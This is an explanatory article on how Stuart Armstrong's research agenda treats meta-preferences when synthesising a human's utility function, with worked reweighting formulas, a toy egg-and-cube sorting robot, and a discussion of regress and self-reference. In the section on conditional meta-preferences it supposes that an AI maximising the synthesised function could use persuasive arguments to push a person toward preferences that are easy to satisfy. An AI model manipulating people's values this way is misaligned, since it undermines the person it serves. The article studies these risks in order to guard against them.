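# Meta-preferences in Stuart Armstrong's plan to synthesise a human utility function

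## What meta-preferences are and how the agenda identifies them

A smoker who wants to quit prefers having a cigarette to going without one, but would also prefer not to crave cigarettes. The craving is an *object-level preference*, a preference about the world or oneself that does not concern other preferences. The wish to lose the craving is a *meta-preference*, a preference about which preferences to have or how to combine them. People also express meta-preferences when they wish they were more generous, more consistent, or less afraid of flying.

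Anyone who wants an AI to act on a person's preferences has to decide how those preferences count. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to do this in his Research Agenda v0.9, posted on an AI safety forum in June 2019. The agenda and the many short posts around it contain arguments and toy models but no experiments on people. Armstrong estimated at least a 10% chance that this route leads to a safe AI and a 95% chance that some of its ideas will help other approaches.

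### What Armstrong wants to build

The goal is a procedure that takes one human, H, and produces one utility function, U_H. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better ones, and an AI given that function as its goal picks the actions it expects to score highest. U_H ranges over states of the world and states of H. These include history, because people care about things like not speaking ill of the dead. U_H describes H at about one moment, so running the procedure in a different month might produce a somewhat different function.

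Human preferences do not naturally take the form of a utility function, as Armstrong grants. His main reason for imposing that form is stability. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he describes a person who swaps chocolate mousse for cherry pie and then cherry pie for maple pie. If the same person would also swap maple pie for mousse, they could repeat these trades indefinitely. In practice they notice the cycle and stop, and the dessert they end up with depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects the same pressure to push any mind that can change its own goals towards some utility function, by a path that nobody chose. He would rather settle on a decent one at the start. Another reason is that a utility function carries over from one agent or situation to another more easily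 than other ways of writing down goals. He also thinks the form excludes very little, since a complicated enough utility function can represent almost any pattern of preference, even one that depends on the order of events.

Armstrong asks only that U_H, the utility function synthesised for a person H, be *adequate*, not philosophically ideal. An adequate U_H causes no disaster as judged by H's own values, and H's strong values keep a strong influence. The procedure corrects factual errors, but if H is selfish, U_H will be selfish too.

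### Why watching people is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that U_H cannot be filled in by observing H's behaviour without further assumptions. They split behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, well or badly. Any R fits any behaviour, given a suitable p. Favouring simple explanations does not help, because the pair (−p, −R), a person who has the opposite wants and pursues them backwards, produces the same actions and is about as simple as (p, R).

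One of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour is that they want only to do whatever they actually do. Under this explanation, a smoker who keeps smoking has no unfulfilled wish to quit, so the meta-preference is left out.

Later work has not removed the obstacle. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports that researchers cannot jointly recover rewards, beliefs and the discounting of the future from behaviour without adding restrictions. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid this obstacle by training a model on behaviour paired with known rewards. That suits robot tasks, where an experimenter set the reward, but nobody has such labelled examples for the whole of a person's preferences.

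According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong's agenda rests on one such assumption, that a person's preferences are the judgements they make inside their own mental models.

### Partial preferences and one-step hypotheticals

Armstrong uses the term *partial preference* for a comparison, within a person's mental model, of situations that differ in one respect. For example, someone deciding whether to invite a friend to the cinema imagines seeing the film with and without the friend and judges one better, leaving nearly everything else out of the picture.

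His post *One-step hypothetical preferences* gives a formal version. A mental model is a collection of variables, and the judgement is a function J that takes two sets of states, A and B. The sign of J(A, B) shows which set the person prefers, and swapping A and B flips the sign. The size of J is the *weight* of the preference, its strength relative to the person's other preferences. Armstrong admits that weight is hard to define. A definition in *Partial preferences and models* compared two fixed settings of one part of the world. He revised it in *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* because it could not express simple thoughts such as "the more people smile, the better".

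At any given moment a person often has only one such model in mind, or none. Someone absorbed in writing isn't thinking about their taste in music, though a question would bring it to mind at once. So Armstrong also counts the preferences that a *one-step hypothetical* would bring out, meaning a short imagined question that doesn't lead the person through a long argument. The question could come in a friend's remark or an email, and the person only has to think about it, not answer. It must be the first such question in the period under study, perhaps a week, so that no earlier one has already influenced the person. It can be strange, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if a living tribe turned up tomorrow. Nobody could ask a real person all these questions, so the AI would have to estimate the reactions.

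Armstrong keeps the questions short because questioning changes people. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) considers a person's attitude to a violin. Armstrong thinks an AI could ask one question, or two at most, before the attitude shifted and tainted any further data. One commenter wondered whether the earlier data might be the tainted part. Another, Avturchin, asked whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force a choice that the person later sticks to, and Armstrong replied "a bit of both". He expects the answers to contradict one another, depending on phrasing and timing, and treats the pattern of contradictions as information. His concession matters for meta-preferences because many people have never asked themselves whether, say, they want their values to be simpler, and asking them may create the meta-preference that the questioner hoped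 to find.

### Finding a meta-preference

The method for meta-preferences is the same. Ask someone whether they would like to be more generous, and they picture two versions of themselves that differ in how much they care about others, and judge one better. Armstrong puts this judgement in the same type as the one about the cinema. It differs only in its object, which is a preference. (The object can also be another meta-preference, and some preferences even refer to themselves.)

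Object-level preferences and meta-preferences are often mixed together. *Simple and composite partial preferences* considers a case from the Notre-Dame fire in which ten firefighters could save a relic said to come from the True Cross, with a 10% chance that all ten die. Armstrong writes out his own reasoning and labels its parts. He labels as object-level that he values medieval artefacts and cares about the years of life that young firefighters stand to lose. He labels as meta-preferences that he should beware of status quo bias and should treat a 10% chance of ten deaths as similar to one certain death, since these govern how the other considerations count. His final answer, to let the relic burn, is not a partial preference, because no single mental model contains it. He also classes the reasoning process that connects these parts as a meta-preference, because it determines what the person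 considers and what they ignore.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong leaves the task of reading all this from a brain largely to neuroscience. People might note down what they are thinking while their brains are monitored for matching changes. Researchers would test whether a pattern of activity represents hunger by checking whether it predicts that the person is about to eat. Concepts like "generous" and "biased", which are common in meta-preferences, would be harder to identify than hunger. An AI would also have to distinguish a person's own judgements from other people's judgements that the person imagines. For example, a smoker who pictures a spouse's disapproval has a mental model in which smoking is judged to be bad, but the judgement is the spouse's.

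### Standard, synthesis and global meta-preferences

Armstrong separates meta-preferences by what they act on, because they do different jobs in building U_H.

*Standard* meta-preferences approve or disapprove of other preferences. Examples are the smoker's wish and "I want to be more generous". The degree of approval, called the *endorsement*, can be positive or negative, and it raises or lowers the weight of the preference it applies to. In *Moral as a preference label*, Armstrong treats the common view that moral preferences should come before selfish ones as a meta-preference for giving more weight to preferences labelled "moral", though people tend to call it a belief.

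A *synthesis meta-preference* concerns the method of combining preferences. The designers fix a default method, the *standard synthesis*, before they consult any meta-preference, so that the procedure always reaches some answer. A person's synthesis meta-preferences can then modify it. For example, many people want their long-term preferences to count for more than their short-term ones, which would give the wish to be thin more weight against the wish to eat cake. Armstrong notes in *Toy model #6* that using rationality to resolve conflicts between preferences also falls into this category. He accepts a synthesis meta-preference only if it bears on the method without dictating the result, so he allows "give simple preferences extra weight" but not "U_H should be simple".

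*Global meta-preferences* are judgements about the whole project or its outcome. For example, a person may fear a future that looks wonderful on inspection but is dreadful underneath. Armstrong thinks that rewriting this fear as an ordinary comparison between preferences, though possible, would lose its point, especially where people only half understand the worry. In his plan, the designers use global meta-preferences to choose the synthesis method or check its results. The designers' views may differ from H's, and they will often rely on their own because few people have any opinion about preference synthesis. Armstrong asks them to be aware when they override H.

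### Fears that people do not endorse

Some mental models are barely conscious. Armstrong suggests treating automatic, belief-like reactions, which philosophers call aliefs, as subconscious partial preferences, and he uses fear as an example. People are glad to be afraid of touching a fire, while someone afraid of flying wants to be rid of the fear. Amusement park rides are a harder case. They are very safe, and nobody wants to be too frightened to get on, but a ride that produced no fear would be dull. The person wants a certain amount of fear, so they neither simply approve nor simply disapprove of it.

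Armstrong calls such cases confusing and gives no rule for them. Elsewhere he has said that he does not count reflexes as values, although a person's attitude to their own reflexes is a valid meta-preference. On that view, the wish to be rid of the fear of flying has to be weighed against the fear only if the fear is a preference rather than a reflex.

### Conditional meta-preferences

Many meta-preferences are conditional, and in *Conditional meta-preferences* Armstrong says he generally thinks of them that way. For example, people want to adopt a philosophical position if someone gives them a very convincing argument, or to abandon a cause if acting on it leads to disaster. Some conditions are less admirable. A person may want to keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but drop it if most of their friends do.

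Conditional meta-preferences are hard to reconcile with one-step hypotheticals. Suppose H thinks, "If I hear a convincing argument for X, I want to prefer X." An AI could take this as permission to supply the argument, however long that takes, and a persuasive enough AI might lead H to almost any preference. If the same AI will later maximise U_H, it also has an incentive to lead H towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong therefore admits a conditional meta-preference only when a short stream of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, is enough to meet its condition. News that a cause has ended in disaster could qualify, but a month of lectures could not. He would also give more weight to conditional meta-preferences that fit a consistent story of who the person is or wants to be, and less to ad hoc ones. He leaves it to machine learning to distinguish them.

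In a footnote to the agenda, Armstrong warns that such meta-preferences can be tricky, as with "if a long theory sounds convincing to me, I want to believe it". Allowing that one would in practice remove the restriction to short questions. He adds that many different theories can sound convincing, so this meta-preference might cancel itself out.

The restriction is imprecise, because length is a rough proxy for manipulation (a slogan can mislead and a long proof can be honest) and the agenda gives no numerical limit for "short". It is also hardest on people who sincerely want to settle their values by philosophy.

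Conditions about H's own circumstances raise a different problem. A well-off person may think, "If I were poor, I would save," when poverty would make them spend. Armstrong treats this thought as a real meta-preference about a distant situation, even though it is a bad prediction of what they would do. The preference H would have when poor is no safer to rely on, because it depends on how H became poor, which an AI could influence. He rejects only judgements that rest on a clear mistake, such as a plan to ask one's personal accountant how to live in poverty.

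### Is there one thing to find?

In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, a short talk to members of the forum LessWrong, Charlie Steiner returned to the smoker and asked what the wish to quit consists of. It might mean that the smoker would take a pill that stopped them smoking if offered one, or that they have certain emotions and ways of talking. It might also mean that, if they saw a superhuman AI in training, they would try to edit its code so that it did not count smoking among their real preferences. Steiner concluded that these share a pattern but no essence. On this view, preferences are patterns that people use to predict and describe one another, and meta-preferences are a subset of them. A commenter on *One-step hypothetical preferences* similarly suspected that nothing in the mind is actually a preference, and that people who use the word are treating a pattern of action as a thing.

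The readings can conflict, as when a smoker talks sincerely about quitting but doesn't take the pill. Armstrong assumes that the judgement inside the smoker's mental model is what counts. This is closest to the reading about emotions and talk, and what the smoker would do with the pill is at most evidence about that judgement. The wish to edit the AI's code looks more like a synthesis or global meta-preference than a standard one, so the choice of reading also affects how the wish influences U_H.

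Armstrong acknowledges that defining preferences as judgements in mental models is a normative assumption, not a discovery about what preferences really are, and Steiner's view on this is similar. Armstrong defends the choice by its consequences. Reasonable variations in the procedure should all give acceptable results, and he says in the Future of Life Institute interview that if a small change produced a disaster, something would be wrong with the whole approach. Nobody has yet built the procedure, so this is still a hope, and it depends heavily on how much power a meta-preference has over the preferences it is about.

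## How meta-preferences change the weight of other preferences

In Armstrong's scheme, a standard meta-preference affects what the AI does only by changing the weights of other preferences. Armstrong gave a first version of the reweighting rule as a formula in 2018, restated it in general terms in the agenda, and then worked through an example with an imaginary robot, so readers can check the arithmetic.

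### The rule in the agenda

Before applying meta-preferences, the AI combines a person's object-level preferences by the default method. It groups similar partial preferences, extends each group into a ranking of all possible worlds by that group's criterion, and takes a weighted sum of the groups. Armstrong expects the sum to resolve most contradictions, because two preferences are seldom exact opposites. For example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games.

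Standard meta-preferences then enter in three steps:

1. The AI combines the meta-preferences of one level by the same method. A smoker may want to lose the craving and also quite like being a smoker, and this step turns the two into one net judgement.
2. That judgement raises or lowers the weights of the preferences below it.
3. The AI combines the lower preferences again, using the new weights.

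Where there are several levels, the AI works from the top down.

A meta-preference does not automatically override lower-level preferences. Armstrong's example is a vague desire to fit in with some formal standard of behaviour, which need not overrule a strong love for a particular person or empathy for an enemy. The meta-preference reduces the weight of the love but leaves most of it. Someone who thinks higher-order preferences deserve extra weight can hold that view as a synthesis meta-preference, but the default method does not assume it.

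Meta-preferences can also influence the grouping. The wish "I would like to be free of bias" contains some idea of what a bias is. If the wish is strong, the AI could group the person's preferences by whether they count as biases under that idea.

### Weight and endorsement

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, the 2018 version, a "value" is any statement about preferences or rewards that the person might agree to. Each value v has a weight w(v) from 0 to 100 and an endorsement θ(v, R) of each reward R, from −1 to 1. The final function is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by a coefficient:

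coefficient of R = sum over all values v of w(v) × θ(v, R)

Armstrong's example is a person who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. The AI could infer both values from the person's occasional indulgence, their shame at giving in, and their efforts to commit in advance to avoiding bacon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that liking bacon has weight 60, wanting to be slim has weight 40, and each fully endorses its own reward. Then the bacon reward gets a coefficient of 60 and the slimness reward gets 40, and the AI looks for the level of indulgence that scores best overall.

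The effect of adding a third value of weight 50 depends on what that value is. If it is "I want to be fat", it endorses the opposite of slimness, so the slimness coefficient drops from 40 to −10 and the AI has a reason to fatten the person. If it is "I don't want to care about my weight", it *unendorses* slimness. The coefficient then drops only to zero, so the AI is indifferent to the person's weight.

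In a comment on the post, Kaj Sotala said he could not see why weight and endorsement had to be separate, or how the scheme would represent someone who dislikes pain and endorses that dislike. Armstrong replied with the three attitudes to body weight (wanting to be thin, wanting to be fat, not wanting to care) and admitted that not all his choices had deep philosophical justifications. The formula can represent Sotala's pain case if the dislike is treated as one value and the approval of it as a second value that increases the first one's weight.

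*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* handles meta-preferences by letting values endorse or unendorse other values, as well as rewards. Its formula takes the values one at a time in some order. To each value's weight, it adds endorsements and subtracts unendorsements from values earlier in the order, each multiplied by the earlier value's own adjusted weight, with zero as the minimum. It then averages the results over all possible orders. For example, suppose a person objects to liposuction with weight 30 and also believes, with weight 20, that all human enhancements are fine. If the belief fully unendorses the objection, the objection's weight drops to 10 when the belief comes first and stays at 30 when the belief comes second, so its final weight is 20.

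Because of the minimum, a meta-preference can weaken a preference but cannot reverse it. The smoker's wish to be rid of the craving, however strong, gives the AI no reason to keep cigarettes away from the smoker. That reason would have to come from something else, such as a preference for being healthy.

In 2018 Armstrong also wanted the weights to reflect opinions that the person had not yet formed. Someone who has never thought about liposuction might come to oppose it after a description that begins "lazy people can cheat by...", and to favour it after one that begins "efficient people can optimise by...". He proposed averaging the weight over possible futures in which the person forms a view without undue influence from the AI. He said that the definition of those futures was vitally important and still unfinished. In the later agenda, he used one-step hypotheticals to draw out such opinions.

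### A robot that sorts eggs and cubes

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the agenda's rule to a robot in a room with four bins and a conveyor belt. The belt brings in *bleggs* (blue eggs) and *rubes* (red cubes) and carries them out if the robot leaves them on it. Armstrong invented the robot because he couldn't find a real machine-learning agent that had overlapping, slightly contradictory models and was transparent enough to use. The robot answers the same question a little differently depending on the phrasing, so each of its preferences has an average weight and a standard deviation.

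The robot prefers a rube in the rube bin to a rube in the blegg bin, with weight 20. It prefers the rube bin to the floor, and the floor to the blegg bin, each with weight 12. For bleggs, the preferences are the same with the bins swapped, but the weights are lower, at 17, 9 and 9. The robot also weakly prefers a rube on the floor to a rube on the belt, with weight 2, and any object on the belt to the same object one step further right, with weight 1.

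The rube weights are slightly inconsistent. Moving a rube from the blegg bin to the floor and then to the rube bin should be worth 12 + 12 = 24, but the direct comparison has a weight of 20. Armstrong's method for such conflicts, from *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences*, treats each preference's weight w as the target for the gap in utility between two outcomes. It chooses the utilities that minimise the sum of w(gap − w)². The weight also multiplies the squared error because, in Armstrong's view, a person who only slightly prefers one outcome to another usually doesn't much mind if the ordering comes out wrong.

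Let a be the gap between the floor and either bin, so that the gap between the bins is 2a. For rubes, the quantity to minimise is

20(2a − 20)² + 12(a − 12)² + 12(a − 12)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 104a = 1088, so a ≈ 10.46. The same calculation for bleggs gives 86a = 740, so a ≈ 8.60. Both match the coefficients Armstrong published. (The formula also reproduces a simpler example in his post on the method. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with weight 1, the gap between A and C comes out as 4/3.)

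Let V_r be 1 for each rube in the rube bin and −1 for each rube in the blegg bin, and let V_b be the equivalent for bleggs. The first synthesis is then 10.46 V_r + 8.60 V_b, plus a term for the belt.

The robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg anywhere else, because subtracting 3 from the rube weight, as for the other blegg preferences, would give a negative weight. Oddly, some belt positions still come out as positively good for a blegg, because the method gives unconnected groups of outcomes the same average utility. When a commenter on *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* asked why the averages should be equal, Armstrong answered that there is no information to tell the groups apart.

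Armstrong then gives the robot two meta-preferences. The first, of weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. This reduces both belt preferences by 2, to zero, which removes the belt term. The second, of weight 1, is that the robot should treat rubes and bleggs symmetrically. This moves every remaining weight by 1 towards the midpoint between the two kinds of object. The rube weights become 19, 11 and 11, and the blegg weights become 18, 10 and 10. A meta-preference of weight 1.5 would have made the two sets equal.

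Recomputing the coefficients from these weights with the same formula gives about 9.84 V_r + 9.22 V_b. Putting a rube in the correct bin is now worth about 7% more than doing so with a blegg, down from about 22% before the meta-preferences were applied.

### A preference about the method

Armstrong adds one synthesis meta-preference, which is to subtract the standard deviation from each weight before combining. It reduces the influence of preferences that the robot reports unsteadily. The result is 9 V_r + 8.40 V_b. (The formula gives these numbers if the standard deviation is 1 for the comparison between bins and 2 for the comparisons with the floor.)

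The final utility function mixes this result with the earlier one, in proportion to the weight of the synthesis meta-preference and a weight assigned to the standard synthesis. If the two weights are equal, the mixture is about 9.42 V_r + 8.81 V_b. If the standard synthesis has nine times the weight, it is about 9.75 V_r + 9.14 V_b.

A standard meta-preference is weighed against preferences whose weights come from the robot's own answers, but a synthesis meta-preference is weighed against a default method that the robot may never have thought about. The designers therefore have to choose the default's weight. If they set it very high, the robot's opinion about the method has almost no effect, and if they set it very low, even a passing opinion overrides the default.

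In this example the choice makes almost no difference to behaviour, because multiplying a whole utility function by a constant changes no decisions, and a rube is worth about 7% more than a blegg under either method. The default weight would matter more for someone who wants their long-term preferences to count several times as much as their short-term ones.

### Deleting a preference

Armstrong acknowledges that the loss of the belt term may seem surprising, since its rewards vary by more than the meta-preference's weight of 2. He explains that meta-preferences act on weights. The effects of the belt preferences add up as an object travels along the belt and out of the room, but each preference is weak, and the rule depends only on the strength of each one.

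The rule therefore affects weak preferences most, however many there are. Suppose a person has hundreds of unrelated preferences of weight 1 for particular places, customs and foods, and a mild wish, of weight 2, for simpler tastes. Applying the wish as in the robot example would delete them all, while a craving of weight 20 would keep nine-tenths of its weight.

This fits poorly with what Armstrong wrote earlier in 2019 about population ethics, the question of how to compare futures with different numbers of people. He said he was very reluctant to discard any preference completely and would rather keep it in a much weaker form. He argued that a weak preference makes little difference to most decisions, and that most AI catastrophes involve utility functions that are too simple.

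Armstrong's example is a person with a vague preference for total utilitarianism (more total wellbeing is better), some egalitarian preferences, and a stock of good and bad cases from history and fiction. The person also has a meta-preference for simple models. The AI predicts that this person would accept the mere addition argument, which starts from the idea that adding people with worthwhile lives makes the world no worse. It also predicts that they would recoil from the "repugnant conclusion" that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, happy one.

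Armstrong uses the wish for simplicity to add some weight to total utilitarianism, because the mere addition argument supports it, but he doesn't delete any preferences. The final function combines total wellbeing, equality, and a third part fitted to the person's examples, which mostly favours helping the worst off. The function allows some inequality in return for large gains in total wellbeing, but it rules out worlds that maximise one of the three and severely sacrifice the others.

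Deleting the belt term to satisfy the robot's mild wish that only bins should matter also removes a reason for caution, a drawback that appears only in unfamiliar conditions. *Full toy model for preference learning* later describes strange objects arriving on the belt, some of them alive and some glowing, and a button the robot can press to stop them. With only the bin terms, the robot has no reason to press it, since it can ignore the objects. With the belt term, a cautious robot might press it, because some of the objects might count as rubes and it would lose utility if they left the room.

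Keeping every preference is also risky. A commenter on the population-ethics example imagined a thousand weak preferences, one of which was meant to stay small but, because of a glitch in its definition, reaches an enormous value in a world full of paperclips. That one term would be enough to make the AI unfriendly. Armstrong agreed, and said that keeping weak preferences was necessary but not sufficient. The belt term is a mild case of a badly defined preference, and the robot is probably better off without its unjustified rewards for bleggs. Setting the minimum weight slightly above zero would build Armstrong's reluctance to discard preferences into the rule, but it would also keep the faulty terms.

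### Identity preferences

Armstrong has a partial answer for *identity preferences*, which concern the kind of person someone wants to be. For example, his wish to understand black holes himself is separate from his wish that some human should understand them. He thinks such preferences are more fragile than preferences about the world, and suggests combining them with a *smooth minimum*, a function that stays close to the lowest of several scores. A large gain on one preference then can't make up for the complete loss of another, as it could in an ordinary sum.

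In the robot example, a second robot joins the first, which says beforehand that it doesn't mind which of them does the sorting. Once work begins, the first robot wants to achieve at least as much as its partner, and it stops caring who gets the next object only after it has caught up. A smooth minimum of the two robots' scores represents this second attitude. If the first robot has a meta-preference for going by its expected future judgements, the AI uses the smooth minimum, even though the robot currently expects its future self not to care.

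A smooth minimum needs a zero point for each preference as well as a weight. Armstrong suggests that unendorsing an identity preference might raise its zero point instead of cutting its weight to nothing. Suppose someone scores 3 for courage and 5 for learning. Courage has more influence on the result because its score is lower. If the person unendorses courage and this raises its score to 7, learning becomes the lower score and matters more. Courage would still matter if its score fell far enough, so the AI would still have a reason not to make the person a coward, even though they wanted to care less about courage.

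Armstrong offered this tentatively. It doesn't help with the belt preferences, which are about objects, and it makes the classification of each preference more important. He suggested that we could ask people whether a given preference belongs in the sum or in the minimum, but few people have considered that question.

### The exchange rate between levels

In the robot example, one point of meta-preference moves one point of weight on each preference it covers. If it moved only half a point, one of the belt preferences would keep a weight of 1. If it moved one and a half points, rubes and bleggs would end up equal. In general, Armstrong says the person's own mental exchange rate between preferences should decide such trade-offs. This works best when a single mental model contains both sides, as when someone pictures giving up an evening with friends to become more disciplined. When no model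 contains both, the one-to-one rate is a stipulation.

The rate also relies on people reporting strength on a consistent scale. A commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* pointed out that people have trouble doing this when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and may not realise it. The commenter wanted a model that learns about such errors from something other than answers to questions. A person who calls both a whim and a lifelong commitment "very important" would give the AI weights that are too close together, and the subtraction would remove preferences it should barely reduce.

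Preferences also need a common unit before anyone can add or subtract them. In the population-ethics example, Armstrong sets the unit for each utility function as the difference between the best and worst results the person could achieve for it. A commenter objected that two people with the same values but different abilities would then have different utility functions. Armstrong accepted that the result also depends on when the calculation happens, and defended the method only as better than the alternatives he knew.

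The line between meta-preferences and ordinary preferences is also uncertain. In *Preference synthesis illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) ranked the Star Wars films by comparing them in pairs, then examined his method. He had wanted to rank *Revenge of the Sith* higher because he thought it a decent film, but it kept losing to films outside the prequel trilogy, and he left it low. He doubted whether the meta-preferences he had used were genuine, since one was largely subconscious and another looked more like a standard preference. How a preference is classified can change the result. If "only the bins should matter" were classified as an ordinary preference of weight 2, the AI would add it to the others, and the belt term would remain.

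## Regress and self-reference

A meta-preference can settle a conflict between two preferences by changing their weights, but meta-preferences also conflict with one another. Someone may want a simple moral system and also think that values are fragile, so that simplifying them would destroy something important. A higher-level preference could resolve this conflict, but something must then determine how much weight that preference gets. The series either continues forever or stops at a preference whose weight no higher preference determines.

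The series is short for most people. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) gives a three-level example: a person has racist instincts, wishes not to have them, and wants their preferences to be consistent. One participant in a forum discussion doubted that most people have articulated preferences beyond two levels, while another said they could keep asking "why" for dozens of layers. The same question comes up at the top level of even a short series.

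Idealisation does not remove the problem. Researchers in several fields define a person's interests as what the person would want after reflection, with full information and no pressure. *Recognising the importance of preference change* points out that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Someone who trusts first impressions more than long reflection would choose different conditions.

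### Frankfurt and Watson

Philosophers encountered this regress in the theory of free will. Frankfurt (1971) argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* that persons differ from other creatures in caring which of their desires moves them to act. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a person's *will* as the desire that produces action, and a *second-order volition* as a wish that a particular desire be one's will. An addict has a second-order volition if they want their desire to stay clean to be the one they act on. Frankfurt called someone who doesn't care which desire is their will a *wanton*.

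Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that higher-order desires are only more desires, so adding them to a conflict doesn't settle which desire should prevail. Frankfurt had recognised that the orders of desire could continue without end, but argued that a decisive commitment to one desire ends the series because it "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson thought this answer merely ruled out further questions, and did so arbitrarily. He argued that the authority to settle such conflicts lies in a person's judgements about what is worth doing, which he took to be different in kind from desires.

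In later work, Frankfurt compared the commitment to checking a sum. Someone who is confident that further checks would give the same answer can stop without being arbitrary. This suggests testing any stopping rule by asking whether another level would change the result.

Like Watson, Armstrong does not give a preference authority just because of its level. His calculation has to finish, though, so he has to say where it stops.

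### Armstrong's stopping rule

In the agenda, each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it, so the AI can combine the highest-level meta-preferences using the standard synthesis and then work down. Synthesis meta-preferences work the same way, except that each level can also change the method for combining the next. Steiner describes this in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* as updating the procedure after each level.

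Suppose H's highest-level meta-preference is that adding up weights is a bad way to settle moral questions. The AI still weighs that view against others at its level by adding up weights. If the view prevails, it can change how the AI combines the preferences below it, but not how the AI counted the view itself.

Armstrong accepts this oddity because the default always produces an answer, even when two meta-preferences of similar weight contradict each other, such as the wish for simplicity and the belief that values are fragile. He also wants to prevent loops. The wish "I want a simple moral system" is itself simple, so it could reinforce itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it starts at weight 10 and adds its current weight to the starting weight of every simple preference, including itself. Its weight then rises to 20, 30, 40 and so on without limit.

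The meta-preference "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, so it could undermine itself. If it starts with a weight of 10 and subtracts that weight from every simple preference, including itself, it falls to 0. It then subtracts nothing, so it returns to 10 and the cycle repeats. The ordering rule prevents both loops because neither meta-preference may act on itself. Armstrong would let meta-preferences determine more of their own synthesis if someone found a method that always reached an answer and did not artificially boost some preferences through feedback.

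The same concern explains why Armstrong allows "simple preferences should get extra weight" but not "U_H should be simple". The AI can apply the first rule by measuring how simple each preference is and adjusting its weight before combining the preferences. The second rule is a condition on the result. The simplicity of U_H depends on the condition's weight, and if that weight depends in turn on the simplicity of U_H, the calculation is circular.

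Some people hold preferences about the result. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* mentions those who strongly prefer pure total utilitarianism to a mixture of 99.99% total utilitarianism and 0.01% something else. A weighted sum cannot satisfy them while any competing preference keeps some weight. Extra weight for simple preferences would move U_H towards what they want, and enough would make it almost as simple as they want. The distinction between method and result therefore constrains how U_H is calculated more than it constrains the outcome.

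In 2018 Armstrong also let values endorse or unendorse whole methods of synthesis. The final function was a weighted sum of the methods' outputs, and values could not change how the weights were calculated. He doubted that many people have strong intuitions about such methods, and suspected that those who do mostly want to benefit a particular object-level value. If he is right, the AI may count some preferences twice, once directly and once as a preference about method.

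### When preferences refer to each other

The ordering rule works only for meta-preferences that can be ordered, and some cannot. Suppose A is "I should follow careful arguments and disregard my wish to trust my gut", and B is "I should trust my gut and disregard my wish to follow arguments". Each is about the other, so neither ranks below the other. In the agenda, Armstrong calls such cycles subtle and leaves some self-referring preferences out of U_H.

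*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* had offered a way to include self-referential values. It sets every value's endorsement of itself to zero, which removes direct self-reference. For longer cycles, Armstrong considered more elaborate tools, such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "eigenmorality", which counts people as moral if they cooperate with other moral people and calculates everyone's morality at once. He settled for a simpler method as adequate, averaging over all orderings of the values, which is how the objection to liposuction got a weight of 20. Within any one ordering, a value can change only the weights of the values after it, so no cycle can form.

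As an example that is not Armstrong's, suppose values A and B each start with weight 1 and fully unendorse each other. If A comes first, it keeps its weight of 1 and B drops to 0. If B comes first, the reverse happens. Averaging over the two orders gives each value a weight of 0.5.

When B's weight is lowered to 0.6, putting A first gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. Putting B first leaves B at 0.6 and reduces A to 0.4. The averages over the two orders are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

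A commenter on *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* suggested an unlimited hierarchy instead. Every level contains a copy of each value, and each copy can endorse or unendorse only values one level down. Any finite number of levels gives a definite answer, and the commenter proposed taking the limit as the number of levels grows.

With initial weights of 1 and 0.6 and a minimum of zero, the successive pairs for A and B are (1, 0.6), (0.4, 0), (1, 0.2), (0.8, 0) and (1, 0), after which nothing changes, so the limit exists. With equal weights, the pairs alternate forever between (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the answer for a finite hierarchy depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even. The commenter thought such a failure to settle might be a useful way to handle contradictions.

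The two methods also differ when A and B disapprove of each other only partly, and when they approve:

| Starting weights and attitudes of A and B | Average over orderings | Unlimited hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, full disapproval | 0.5 and 0.5 | alternates between (1, 1) and (0, 0) |
| 1 and 0.6, full disapproval | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 and 1, half-strength disapproval | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
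| 1 and 1, full approval | 1.5 and 1.5 | grows without limit |

The hierarchy's answer of (1, 0) passes Frankfurt's test because adding another level leaves it unchanged. The average of (0.7, 0.3) fails because if A has weight 0.7 and fully disapproves of B, then B's original 0.6 should fall to zero. The average is still closer to what Armstrong means by adequate, since B was fairly strong and keeps some influence.

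Frankfurt's test does not determine an answer when the weights are equal. Any two weights that add up to 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1, would remain unchanged if another level were added, and only the symmetry of the case favours 0.5 and 0.5. A rule that selects one such pair adds something that was not in the person's preferences.

Steiner distinguishes two ways of dealing with an endless series of meta-preferences. One is to treat each level as generating the level below, and look for a point at which a mind would approve of its own judgements. The other, which he prefers, is to treat higher levels as patches to the object level, with corrections that quickly become small. The corrections shrink this way in the half-strength case, where the weights go 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, each change half the size of the one before. Designers who stopped after a few levels would lose little, but they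 would need some reason to expect the corrections from human meta-preferences to shrink this quickly.

Mutual approval is a more serious problem for the average over orderings. If ten values of weight 1 all fully endorse one another, their weights in any order are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, so each averages about 102. An ideology whose parts all endorse one another would overwhelm preferences that stand alone. The method always reaches an answer but does not prevent the feedback Armstrong warned about in the agenda.

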